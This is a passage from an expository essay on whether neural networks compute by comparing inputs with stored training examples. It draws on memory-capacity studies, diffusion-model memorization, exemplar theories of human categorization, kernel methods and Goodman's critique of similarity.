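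This confirms the Hopfield description in a case built to suit it. It also shows that "retrieval" can be a misleading name for the result, since the layer used stored points to calculate an estimate that might equal none of them. Smart and colleagues leave open whether networks with many layers carry out several such steps on harder tasks. In related work, researchers study whether transformers perform regression on the examples in their prompts.

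*Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (Kim, 2026) measured attention inside much larger models that generate images from text. In one of them, SDXL, the layers that connect the image to the text use only text tokens as stored patterns, so the memory is again the user's prompt. Kim replaced the prompt with a different one partway through generation. The new prompt affected the image only if the switch came early, and by the midpoint the original prompt had largely determined SDXL's image. This shows when the models use the prompt, but it is consistent with any account in which attention reads the prompt.

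Another of Kim's measurements depends more closely on the Hopfield analysis, which predicts that replacing softmax with a function that can output zeros should move a layer's output toward the best-matching pattern. In SDXL and two newer models, the change in output pointed largely in the same direction as the sparse version's output at every step of generation, while a control with shuffled tokens showed no alignment. Exaggerating the part of the change in that direction improved the images, while exaggerating only the rest made SDXL's images worse and gave almost no benefit in FLUX.2, one of the newer models.

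## Network weights as a memory of the training data

Attention retrieves information from the prompt, so it cannot explain how a model names the capital of France when the answer is not in the prompt. The model no longer has access to its training text, so anything it kept from that text must be in its weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked for this information in the feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights.

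### What feed-forward layers match and add

Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer turns a token's vector x into

FF(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Each kᵢ is a row of one weight matrix and each vᵢ a row of another. As in attention, the layer compares its input with a set of keys and adds up the matching values. But these keys and values are learned weights that stay the same for every prompt, and the coefficients don't have to add up to 1.

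An untrained layer has the same form, so we can't learn what the keys match from the formula alone. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked ten keys at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that each key matched most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key and 3.6 per key on average.

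Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". Those in the upper layers more often matched a topic or meaning, such as television shows or being part of something. The students saw only the strongest matches, so the test does not show how selective a key is on ordinary text.

Each value can be converted into a ranking of the vocabulary to see what it adds. In the first ten layers, the value's top token was almost never the one that followed its key's strongest match in the training text. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small minority.

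A layer also rarely relies on a single value. On 4,000 texts outside the training set, between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value. When a value's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may store very common patterns whole. In other cases, the layer blends hundreds of values, and its keys match patterns that many training texts share.

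### Facts as sums of outer products

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyzed how a weight matrix can store specific facts. Each input, such as "France", has a vector e, and each answer, such as "Paris", has a vector u. The outer product ueᵀ is a table with the number uᵢeⱼ in row i and column j. The memory W is the sum of the outer products for all the facts. Multiplying W by the vector of a query q gives

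W e_q = Σₓ (eₓ · e_q) uₓ,

where uₓ is the answer stored for input x. Every stored answer contributes in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query, as in a kernel machine. The model then gives the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

If the input vectors are at right angles, only the right answer contributes to the output. Otherwise, the other stored facts interfere. Suppose the vectors have two entries and each capital has the same vector as its country: (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Japan, (0.6, 0.8) for Italy and (0.8, 0.6) for Egypt. W then has four numbers, however many facts it stores. The table shows how the result of the query "France" changes as W stores more facts.

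| Facts stored | Score of "Paris" | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|
| France, Japan | 1.00 | 0.00 (Tokyo) |
| France, Japan, Italy | 1.36 | 1.20 (Rome) |
| France, Japan, Italy, Egypt | 2.00 | 2.18 (Cairo) |

With four facts, the memory outputs "Cairo" because the vectors for France, Italy and Egypt overlap, even though no one stored that association.

Gradient descent produces sums of this kind. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, each training example changes the matrix by the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that any linear layer trained this way can therefore be written as a function of its training data. For a single layer, this makes concrete Domingos's claim that weights superpose the training examples.

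With d entries per vector, only d vectors can be at right angles to each other, so a memory that avoids all interference can store only d facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix that tolerates some interference can store a number of facts proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random and every fact has a different answer. When many inputs share an answer, the capacity can fall to d, as in earlier work by Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti. The plain sum can carry at most a quarter of the load that an optimal matrix can, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026).

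Nichani and colleagues also trained small one-layer transformers to find a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. The number of facts the transformers could learn grew in proportion to their number of weights. Attention takes information from the prompt, but its weights could also store facts from the training data, as could those of the feed-forward layer. A model with fewer weights in one could make up for it with more in the other.

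No storage scheme can do much better. If each of N facts has one of M equally likely answers, storing them all takes N log₂ M bits. A model with fewer bits cannot store every fact, and it makes the fewest errors by storing the ones that come up most often. Cabannes and colleagues had considered the same strategy when they studied how a memory's error falls as the memory grows.

### How much text the weights can hold

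Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. A model that gives a text the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. They counted how many bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻³⁰, the trained model has memorized 70 bits of it. A correct sum in the training text contributes few bits if the reference model can also do addition.

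One study measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the number of bits a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights memorized 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity by only 9%.

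Morris and colleagues cite a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token.

| Bits stored per weight | Capacity of 8 billion weights | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.78 GB | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 2 GB | 0.001 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 0.002 |
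| 32 | 32 GB | 0.017 |

The figure of 3.6 comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 400. Indirect evidence supports the figure up to 1.5 billion weights. Morris and colleagues used a model's estimated capacity to predict how well someone could tell its training texts from other texts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three training sets, and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

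Other measurements are lower. Morris and colleagues report an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for a different family of transformers, which is an amount achieved, not a limit. The last row of the table uses no measurement and assumes that every bit of the model's 32-bit weights stores text. Even then, there is less than a fiftieth of a bit per token.

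According to Morris and colleagues, the training text takes up about 7 terabytes. That is under 4 bits per token, which is too little for uncompressed text, but the total is still about 1,900 times the model's estimated capacity of 3.6 gigabytes. The weights therefore cannot hold the whole corpus word for word, though they can hold parts of it exactly, because a model need not divide its capacity evenly across the text. At 4 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes would be enough for about 7 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the corpus, if the model stored nothing else.

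Neural networks can store training text exactly. When Morris and colleagues trained models on very small sets of real text, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the completion rate fell until it matched the rate for text outside the training set, so the remaining successes came from good prediction. The researchers had removed all duplicates, but ordinary training text repeats some passages many times, and models are more likely to store those.

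In the same experiments, models' predictions on new text got worse just before the training set reached their capacity, and started to improve only once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that a model that can no longer store every text separately has to share information between texts and so learns general patterns.

### From memorized images to new ones

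Image-generating diffusion models make a similar transition. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, describe these models as associative memories. Training writes images into the memory, and generating an image is an attempt to recall one. If a model fits its training set perfectly, the noise-removal process lowers the energy

E(x) = −(1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²),

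where the xᵢ are the training images and β is 1 divided by twice the noise variance. This is close to the energy behind the Hopfield update, with distances in place of dot products. *In search of dispersed memories* (2023) shows that the two energy landscapes become identical at low noise.

The energy of such a memory can have low points, called spurious states, that match nothing it stored. For two stored points at 0 and 1 on a line, the energy has only one low point, at 0.5, whenever β is 2 or less. Pham and colleagues predicted that diffusion models would develop spurious states once the training set became too large to memorize.

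They tested this on four image collections, training a separate model on each of 38 training sets per collection, from two images up to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. The researchers sorted the results into three groups:

- memorized images, which nearly match a training image
- spurious images, which match no training image but nearly match another generated one
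- generalized images, which match neither

On CIFAR-10, memorization fell mostly between 2,000 and 16,000 training images. Spurious images peaked at about 4% of the output, with 5,862 training images, and then became rare as generalized images came to make up most of the output. One model trained on pictures of clothes repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve, though its training set contained none. In a model with a quarter as many weights, spurious images on CIFAR-10 peaked at 2,568 training images, which fits the idea that a smaller memory fills up with fewer images.

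The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choices. They set the limits for a "near match" by inspecting the data for each training set. When they generated eight times as many images instead of four times as many, the peak rose to about 6% because more images had a chance to match. The three phases occurred in the same order in all four collections.

Pham and colleagues call new images failed recalls. That explains when new images appear but not why they look like sensible pictures. Almost no noise is left at the end of generation, so a model that fitted the energy perfectly would produce only copies of training images. New images depend on how a real network differs from that ideal model, and the formula does not include the network. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), which includes this work, adds that the theory of associative memory applies particularly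 while a model is memorizing.

### Geometric memory

Even a model that only has to memorize separate facts may store more than a list of them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The training examples gave pairs of neighboring points, so each model had to memorize the graph in its weights. It then received the last point of a path and had to name the first point after the center.

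With outer-product storage, the model would have to look up the last point's neighbor, then that point's neighbor, and so on, for up to ten steps. The researchers gave it no help with the steps in between. They trained it on the right answers for 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest, whose points had appeared in training only as neighboring pairs. On maps of up to 50,000 points, accuracy was far above chance and in some cases reached 100%.

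The vectors for the points explain how this was possible. In an outer-product memory these vectors are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W contains all the associations:

score(a, b) = eₐᵀ W e_b.

In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the associations:

score(a, b) = eₐ · e_b.

After training, the vectors for the first and last points of a path were closer to each other than to the vectors for points on other paths, although no pair in the training data linked them. Finding the first point then takes one comparison instead of ten lookups. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, models failed at the task.

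This geometric arrangement also appeared in models that learned only the neighboring pairs, so the training examples for finding paths did not cause it. A lack of space did not cause it either, since the models had room to store every pair separately, according to the capacity results of Nichani and colleagues. On very small maps, separate storage came first, after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred.

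These models answer by comparing vectors, but the vectors encode relations that appear in no training example. The models therefore do more than look up stored examples, because training has combined many examples into the vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that geometric memory is less exact than separate storage and may produce false associations between nearby items. Their evidence of reasoning comes only from artificial tasks, and they can partly explain the geometry in a much simpler kind of network but not in transformers.

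## The case that comparison with stored examples is a form of thought

Some psychologists believe that whenever people decide what kind of thing they are looking at, they compare it with stored examples. If these psychologists are right, and if sorting things into kinds is part of thinking, then a network could compare inputs with examples and still think. The lookup reading assumes otherwise, since it treats such comparison as the opposite of working out an answer.

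Theories of classification differ over what a person remembers about a category. According to rule theories, people remember a definition, such as "a triangle has three straight sides". According to prototype theories, they remember a typical or average member and judge how similar a new item is to it. According to exemplar theories, they remember individual members and add up the new item's similarity to each.

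Many everyday categories have no agreed definition, which is a problem for rule theories. Some evidence supports prototype theories. When people study several distorted versions of a pattern, they classify the undistorted original about as well as the versions they studied, although they have never seen it. Their ability to classify the original also fades more slowly. These results look as if people had stored an average of the versions they studied.

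### The context model

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people could do all this without storing an average, because the original pattern resembles many of the studied ones. In their context model, two identical items have a similarity of 1, and each difference multiplies the similarity by a number between 0 and 1. A single important difference can therefore outweigh any number of resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in most respects, but nobody concludes that it is one. The model then gives the probability that someone puts an item in category A:

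P(A) = (summed similarity to stored members of A) / (summed similarity to all stored items).

A person can produce the same P(A) without computing this sum. If each stored item comes to mind first with a probability proportional to its similarity to the new item, the person can copy the category of whichever item comes to mind first. Medin and Schaffer called the mechanism "in a sense, a device for reasoning by analogy".

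In one experiment, 32 volunteers learned to sort nine cards into two categories. The cards showed geometric figures that varied in color, shape, size and number, with two values for each. With the values written as 1 and 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The volunteers went through the cards up to 16 times and found out after each answer whether it was right.

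The most typical member of A would be 1111, which was not among the nine cards. Card 1110 is closer to 1111 than card 1010 is, so prototype theories predict that 1110 is easier to learn. The context model predicts the opposite, because 1110 closely resembles two cards in the wrong category. The table gives the model's probabilities when each difference multiplies similarity by 0.2.

| Card | Differences from 1111 | Cards that differ in one feature | Context model's P(A) | Average errors in learning |
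|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 | One in A, two in B | 76% | 4.9 |
| 1010 | 2 | Two in A, none in B | 92% | 3.3 |

Across all nine cards, the ranking of errors during learning correlated at 0.99 with the context model's predictions and at 0.81 with those of a general model that covers prototype theories. But when the volunteers then classified all 16 possible cards without feedback, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79. The evidence for exemplars in this experiment therefore comes mainly from the learning errors.

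Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces. Only 14 of 32 volunteers learned the task, but all 14 then responded faster to the face coded 1010 than to the one coded 1110. Another experiment tested whether people also recognize cards by similarity. Volunteers correctly identified a new card as new 38% of the time if it closely resembled two of the cards they had studied, and 24% of the time if it closely resembled four.

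The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda later objected that such experiments use few items and poorly separated categories, which encourages people to memorize individual items. The objection has some force here, since the volunteers saw the same nine cards repeatedly, and 13 of the 32 still had not learned them after 16 rounds. Everyday categories such as "bird" have far more members and more structure. If a category's members cluster around a typical one, a prototype is also better for generalizing from a few examples.

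### Distance, sensitivity and attention

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) extends the theory to features that vary by degrees, such as size. Each item becomes a point in a psychological space, and similarity falls exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance), where distance = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|.

The weight wₖ is the attention a person pays to feature k, and c is the person's sensitivity to differences. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each feature multiplies the similarity by its own factor, as in the context model.

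Suppose a new item lies at distances 1 and 2 from the two stored members of A, and at distances 1.5 and 3 from the two stored members of B.

| c | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.273 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.0006 | 92% |

With a high c, the nearest stored item decides almost everything. With a low c, all the stored items count about equally.

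The attention weights explain a puzzling result from 1961, when Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied six ways to divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in three two-valued features. In a Type II division, an object's group depends on whether two of its features match, and the third feature is irrelevant. In a Type IV division, an object belongs to one group if it has at least two of that group's three typical features. People found Type II easier, although its groups contain objects that look less alike.

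The table shows the generalized context model's average accuracy in classifying the objects. Total attention is fixed, and when it is divided equally, each difference multiplies similarity by 0.2.

| Division | Equal attention to three features | All attention on two features |
|---|---|---|
| Type II | 72% | 85% |
| Type IV | 79% | 71% |

If people ignore the irrelevant feature, Type II becomes the easier task. The model therefore predicts that the order will reverse when people cannot attend to features separately. Psychologists call such features integral, and a color's brightness and saturation are a standard example. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 people on the six tasks with such stimuli and found that Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V, as the model predicted.

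Because the weights and c are adjustable, the model can fit many results after the fact, so predictions from independent data are more convincing. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky had people learn to identify 16 stimuli individually. He used how often they confused the stimuli to place them in a psychological space, then used the distances to predict performance in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention shifted from one task to another.

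Attention weights have the same role here as the matrix M in the recursive feature machine.

### Amnesia and the number of memory systems

Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported in 1993 that people with amnesia could learn a category of dot patterns about as well as healthy people, but were worse at recognizing the patterns they had studied. They concluded that the brain has a system for learning categories that does not depend on memory for individual items. If they are right, exemplar theories are wrong about at least some category learning.

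Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that a single store of exemplars could produce both results if amnesia lowers c. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that classification depends on an item's relative similarity to the categories, while recognition depends on its total similarity to everything in memory.

For example, suppose the stored members of A lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and those of B at 7, 8 and 9. The table compares an old item at 1 with a new one at 1.5.

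| c | P(A) for the new item | Total similarity, old item | Total similarity, new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 2.31 | 2.16 |

With poor memory, the old and new items seem almost equally familiar, so recognition fails. Classification hardly suffers, because both items are still much nearer to category A than to category B. Medin and Schaffer had similarly explained why people forget prototypes slowly. They supposed that stored items become less distinct over time, so a studied item loses the advantage of matching its own memory exactly, which an unseen prototype never had.

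Nosofsky and Johansen extended this reply to other findings that seemed to require several systems, again by allowing attention and sensitivity to vary. These explanations show that one store could be enough to produce the findings, but they don't rule out that the brain has two.

### The same formula as kernel regression

The connection between exemplar models and kernel methods is exact. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) proved that a similarity that falls exponentially with psychological distance is a kernel. If stored members of category A have the value 1 and those of category B the value 0, the generalized context model's probability of choosing A equals the prediction of kernel regression.

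John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) is closer to a kernel machine. It is a small neural network that stores exemplars and uses gradient descent to learn a weight for each one, along with the attention weights. For an item far from every stored exemplar, the two psychological models can differ in the same way as the two kernel methods did at x = 10. The generalized context model may still strongly favor the nearer category, while ALCOVE's weighted sums approach 0 and its choices approach chance.

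A model with adjustable exemplar weights can also learn the examples without learning the category. Suppose two stored items have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and the model has to output 1 for one and −1 for the other. Weights of 100 and −100 achieve this, but weights that large override the similarity that was supposed to guide generalization. A model that stores examples and fits them perfectly may therefore classify new items badly. Statisticians prevent this by penalizing large weights, and ALCOVE gets a similar effect from a low learning rate if each item it trains on is new.

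F. Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese showed in 1995 that exemplar models also perform a statistical calculation called kernel density estimation. If a category's stored members are a random sample, a new item's average similarity to them estimates how often the category produces items like it. The summed similarity is this average multiplied by the number of stored members, so it also reflects how common the category is. P(A) is therefore the probability that the item belongs to A under Bayes' rule, with estimates in place of the true frequencies. Someone who compares a new animal with remembered ones in this way is, in effect, weighing evidence about what it is.

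### Barsalou's indistinguishability argument

Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that researchers cannot tell from behavior alone whether people store exemplars or abstractions. An abstraction can retain detailed information about which features occur together, not just a single average, and a model that uses this information can give the same answers as one that stores every item.

The context model itself provides an example. Suppose that items have two features, and that each difference multiplies similarity by s. Of a category's n stored members, let n₁ share the new item's first feature, n₂ its second, and n₁₂ both. The summed similarity is then

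s²n + s(1 − s)(n₁ + n₂) + (1 − s)²n₁₂.

If s = 0.2, the new item is 11 and the stored members are 11, 11 and 10, the similarities add up to 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. The tallies are n = 3, n₁ = 3, n₂ = 2 and n₁₂ = 2, and the formula gives 0.12 + 0.80 + 1.28, which is also 2.2. Someone who remembered only the tallies would classify every new item the same way as someone who remembered every stored item.

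Prototype and exemplar models can also be two extremes of a single model. In John Anderson's rational model (1990), people group similar items into clusters and compare new items with the clusters. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that the rational model becomes the context model in special cases where every cluster contains a single item. Experiments can therefore reject a particular prototype model, as Medin and Schaffer's did with data on learning errors, without rejecting every model that stores abstractions.

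### The argument from precedent

The idea that general thought consists of comparing particular cases is much older than these models. In *Hume and cognitive science*, Collier (2005) interprets the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume as defending an exemplar-based theory of general thought and language, and considers the theory plausible.

In *Concepts and Categories*, Medin and Rips write that no one doubts that concepts are fundamental to mental life. If people apply concepts by comparing new items with remembered ones, then comparison with stored examples is sometimes part of thinking. In that case, proving that a neural network works by such comparison would not by itself prove that it does not think.

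The argument is valid, but it only removes one reason for denying that networks think, without giving any reason to believe that they do. Kernel regression on three points uses the same formula as the generalized context model, and nobody would say that it thinks. The argument also does not apply to Block's machine, which finds only exact matches and has no measure of similarity.

Its psychological premise is also uncertain. Smith and Minda's objection suggests that people may rely on exemplars mainly in small, artificial tasks, and Barsalou's argument suggests that people's answers cannot show whether they rely on exemplars at all. If tallies and remembered items could produce the same answers, critics who see only a network's answers cannot conclude that it "merely compares" either.

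Exemplar models also explain only one ability, classification. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, describes their usual subject as adults' categorization of abstract visual forms when prior knowledge contributes little. A person who sorts cards by similarity can also plan a journey or check a proof, and the models don't imply that those activities work the same way. The precedent would apply to a language model's other abilities only if exemplar theories could explain much more than classification.

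### Exemplars in language

Some researchers have tried to extend the theories to language. Jones (2018) discusses models of word meaning that store individual episodes of a word's use. In these models, a general meaning arises only at retrieval, when many episodes contribute at once.

In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) went further and proposed that children learn all of language this way. On his account, they store the utterances they hear and never form separate rules. To produce or understand something new, they draw an analogy across many stored examples, weighting each by its similarity to the target for the task at hand. He applied this to word meanings, word endings, word sequences, sentence patterns and speech sounds.

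Critics replied that the analogies depend on the abstractions they were meant to replace. English speakers who can say "my cat's tail" can also say "my neighbor's cat's tail", but not "my neighbor's my cat's tail". To extend the pattern correctly, they have to treat "my neighbor" and "my cat" as the same kind of grammatical unit even though the words differ, and a measure of similarity that includes such units already contains some grammar.

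Other evidence comes from syntactic priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after hearing it. The sentences "Susan brought a book to Stella" and "Susan brought a book to study" look alike but have different structures, and such pairs do not prime each other. *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena* argues that Ambridge's account cannot explain why priming also occurs between languages, where the words have little in common, or in people with amnesia. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) added that brains and machines can both store exemplars, but forming categories and storing abstractions is fundamental to both. MacWhinney (2020), in *The role of competition and timeframes*, accepted that learners need a rich store of examples, but argued that the examples compete with more general patterns that emerge from them.

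In *Abstractions made of exemplars or 'You're all right, and I've changed my mind'*, Ambridge (2020) largely conceded that the choice between exemplars and abstractions is "something of a false dichotomy", and proposed that people store the examples they hear and build abstractions out of them. The most ambitious extension of exemplar theory therefore no longer supports the claim that people handle language by comparing examples alone.

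### What the models take as given

In Medin and Schaffer's experiment, the model received each card as four digits encoding features the researchers had chosen, while the volunteers' eyes and brains had to find a colored shape on a white card. For photographs, nobody can simply write down the features that people use. Peterson (2018) pointed out that psychologists cannot observe mental representations directly and have to infer them from behavior such as similarity judgments. An exemplar model starts with this representation already made, so it leaves out whatever thinking goes into producing it.

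That missing part is central for neural networks. In the experiments on feature learning, a network's success on images depended largely on how training changed its tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs. If most of the intelligence lies in a good measure of similarity, a precedent that concerns only the comparison gives little guidance about that measure.

In exemplar theories, people also still have the examples in memory when they answer. Medin and Schaffer meant their model to describe retrieval, in which seeing a card brings similar cards to mind. An ordinary trained network has no stored examples to retrieve. The attention layers that Ramsauer and colleagues filled with training data resemble an exemplar model much more closely.

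## The case that kernel and memory descriptions are trivial

The triviality objection is that we learn nothing particular about networks from the kernel formulas. If we can write every function as a kernel machine, then learning that a trained network is one gives us no information about it. The objection applies both to people who say that networks merely compare inputs with examples and to people who reply that comparison is a form of thought, because both assume that the formulas are informative about networks in particular.

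### Two constructions that fit any function

Take any function f and let K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). This is a kernel, because it is the dot product of two lists with one entry each, f(x) and f(x′). As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain, any choice of features gives a valid kernel. Now store a single point c at which f is not zero, and give it the coefficient 1/f(c). The kernel machine then computes

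f(x)f(c) / f(c) = f(x).

For example, let f(x) = x² + 1 and store the point 1. Since f(1) = 2, the coefficient is 0.5. At x = 3 the kernel is f(3) × f(1) = 10 × 2 = 20, and multiplying by the coefficient gives 10, which is f(3). The construction works equally well if f(x) is the xth digit of π. It also meets the strict definition of a kernel machine that Bell and colleagues use, with a fixed coefficient and a constant b of 0, so tightening the definition does not remove the problem. Nobody can compute this kernel without already having f.

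The other construction keeps an ordinary kernel and lets the coefficient depend on the input. With the same function and stored point, let K(x, 1) = exp(−(x − 1)²), which is never zero, and the coefficient be f(x)/K(x, 1).

| x | Similarity to the stored point | Coefficient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 13.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 546 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 231 million | 26 |

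As x moves away from 1, the similarity falls toward zero and the coefficient grows to compensate. Because the coefficient can compensate for any nonzero similarity, any other kernel that is never zero would work just as well.

Domingos's coefficients also depend on x, but his formula determines them. Each one is an average of the model's errors on one example during training, weighted by the similarity between that example and x. If the similarity stays positive, the coefficient must lie between the smallest and largest of those errors. Suppose a model's output starts at 0 everywhere and the model trains by gradient flow on the single example (1, 2). Its error falls from 2 toward 0, so the coefficient for x = 3 cannot exceed 2, let alone reach 546. This limit disappears if the similarity changes sign during training, because the average divides by the sum of the weights, which can then be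 close to 0.

Memory descriptions have the same weakness, because we can read any matrix as an outer-product memory of the kind that Nichani and colleagues studied. For example, one 2 × 2 matrix rotates every point by 90 degrees around the origin. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it is the sum of two outer products, each storing one of these pairs. The query (3, 4) is not stored, but the matrix combines the two stored answers into 3 × (0, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0) = (−4, 3), which is the correct rotation.

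### The representer theorem

These constructions are artificial, but a standard theorem of statistics produces sums over training examples in ordinary problems. It concerns a learner that chooses weights w so as to minimize its error on the training examples plus a penalty that grows with the length of w. According to the representer theorem, the best w is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Its output on a new input is therefore a weighted sum of dot products with those inputs. If the learner uses features instead of raw inputs, the dot products become kernel values:

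f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The proof uses only the Pythagorean theorem. Any w is the sum of a part built from the training inputs and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has a dot product of zero with every training input, so it does not affect the errors, but it makes w longer, which raises the penalty. The best w is therefore built entirely from the training inputs.

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. The weight vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit it, and their squared lengths are 5, 10 and 25. The shortest, (1, 2), is a multiple of the input. The other two equal (1, 2) plus (2, −1) and (1, 2) plus (4, −2). These added vectors are at right angles to the input, so they increase the length without changing the fit.

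*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the theorem as a kind of dimensionality reduction. Even if the list of features is infinitely long, the learner has to find only one coefficient per training example. This makes kernel methods practical, but it does not show whether the resulting function is a rule or a list of cases. The proof relies on two facts about the fitting problem: the errors depend only on the outputs at the training points, and the penalty favors short weights. It does not mention how the learner found w or how well w works on new inputs.

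With a different penalty, the trained model may no longer be a weighted sum of its examples. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2008), in *When is there a representer theorem?*, proved that the theorem holds for exact fits to every possible dataset only if the penalty depends only on the length of w and never decreases as that length grows. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) also proves that this condition is necessary, under mild assumptions. Statisticians often penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead. In the example, the best exact fit is then (0, 2.5), which has a penalty of 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). No multiple of the training input (1, 2) equals (0, 2.5), so this model is not a weighted sum of its examples. Yet both models consist of two numbers that multiply the input, and it would be odd to say that only one of them consults a stored example.

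Hofmann and colleagues give another example of how little the form of the sum tells us. Their classifier keeps only the average of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose class A contains 1 and 3, with average 2, and class B contains 6 and 8, with average 7. With the plain product as the kernel, the score for x = 4 is

4 × 2 − 4 × 7 + 22.5 = 2.5,

and a positive score means class A. We can also write this as a comparison with all four examples:

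(4 × 1 + 4 × 3)/2 − (4 × 6 + 4 × 8)/2 + 22.5 = 2.5.

The formula is the same whether the classifier stores two averages or four examples. Barsalou similarly argued that we cannot tell from people's behavior whether they store averages or examples.

The sum in Domingos's theorem likewise runs over the training examples because the loss is a sum over them. Domingos notes in a remark that if the loss also contains a penalty on the weights, which belongs to no example, the penalty's effect goes into b. His formula groups the changes made in training by the part of the loss that caused them.

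### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until we specify how they are similar. Counting shared properties can't measure similarity if every class of things counts as a property, because every pair of things then shares the same number. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the pair and the whole trio, and in a universe of ten, any two share 256.

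Counting only the important properties does not settle which things are similar, because importance depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman imagined three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water colored red with a drop of dye. The two colorless liquids look most alike, but to a thirsty person the two glasses of water are more similar. Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". Once we fill the blank by saying how two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous, since saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilos only says that they both weigh 20 kilos.

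Goodman made the same point about prediction. Whatever value comes next, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so the principle that the future will be like the past rules out no prediction. In the earlier three-point example, the plain product kernel predicted 100 at x = 10 and the Gaussian kernel machine predicted almost 0. Both predictions follow from "similarity to the stored points". All the differences between the two machines come from the kernel, which fills Goodman's blank.

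Goodman allowed one exception, for cases where several laboratory methods for comparing colors or musical pitches yield nearly the same map. He wrote that closeness on that map can then serve as a standard measure of similarity under those conditions. Nosofsky's work on categorization partly meets this requirement, since his distances came from a separate task. A similarity measure is informative if someone can obtain it without looking at the answers it is supposed to explain.

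### Rocks, walls and programs

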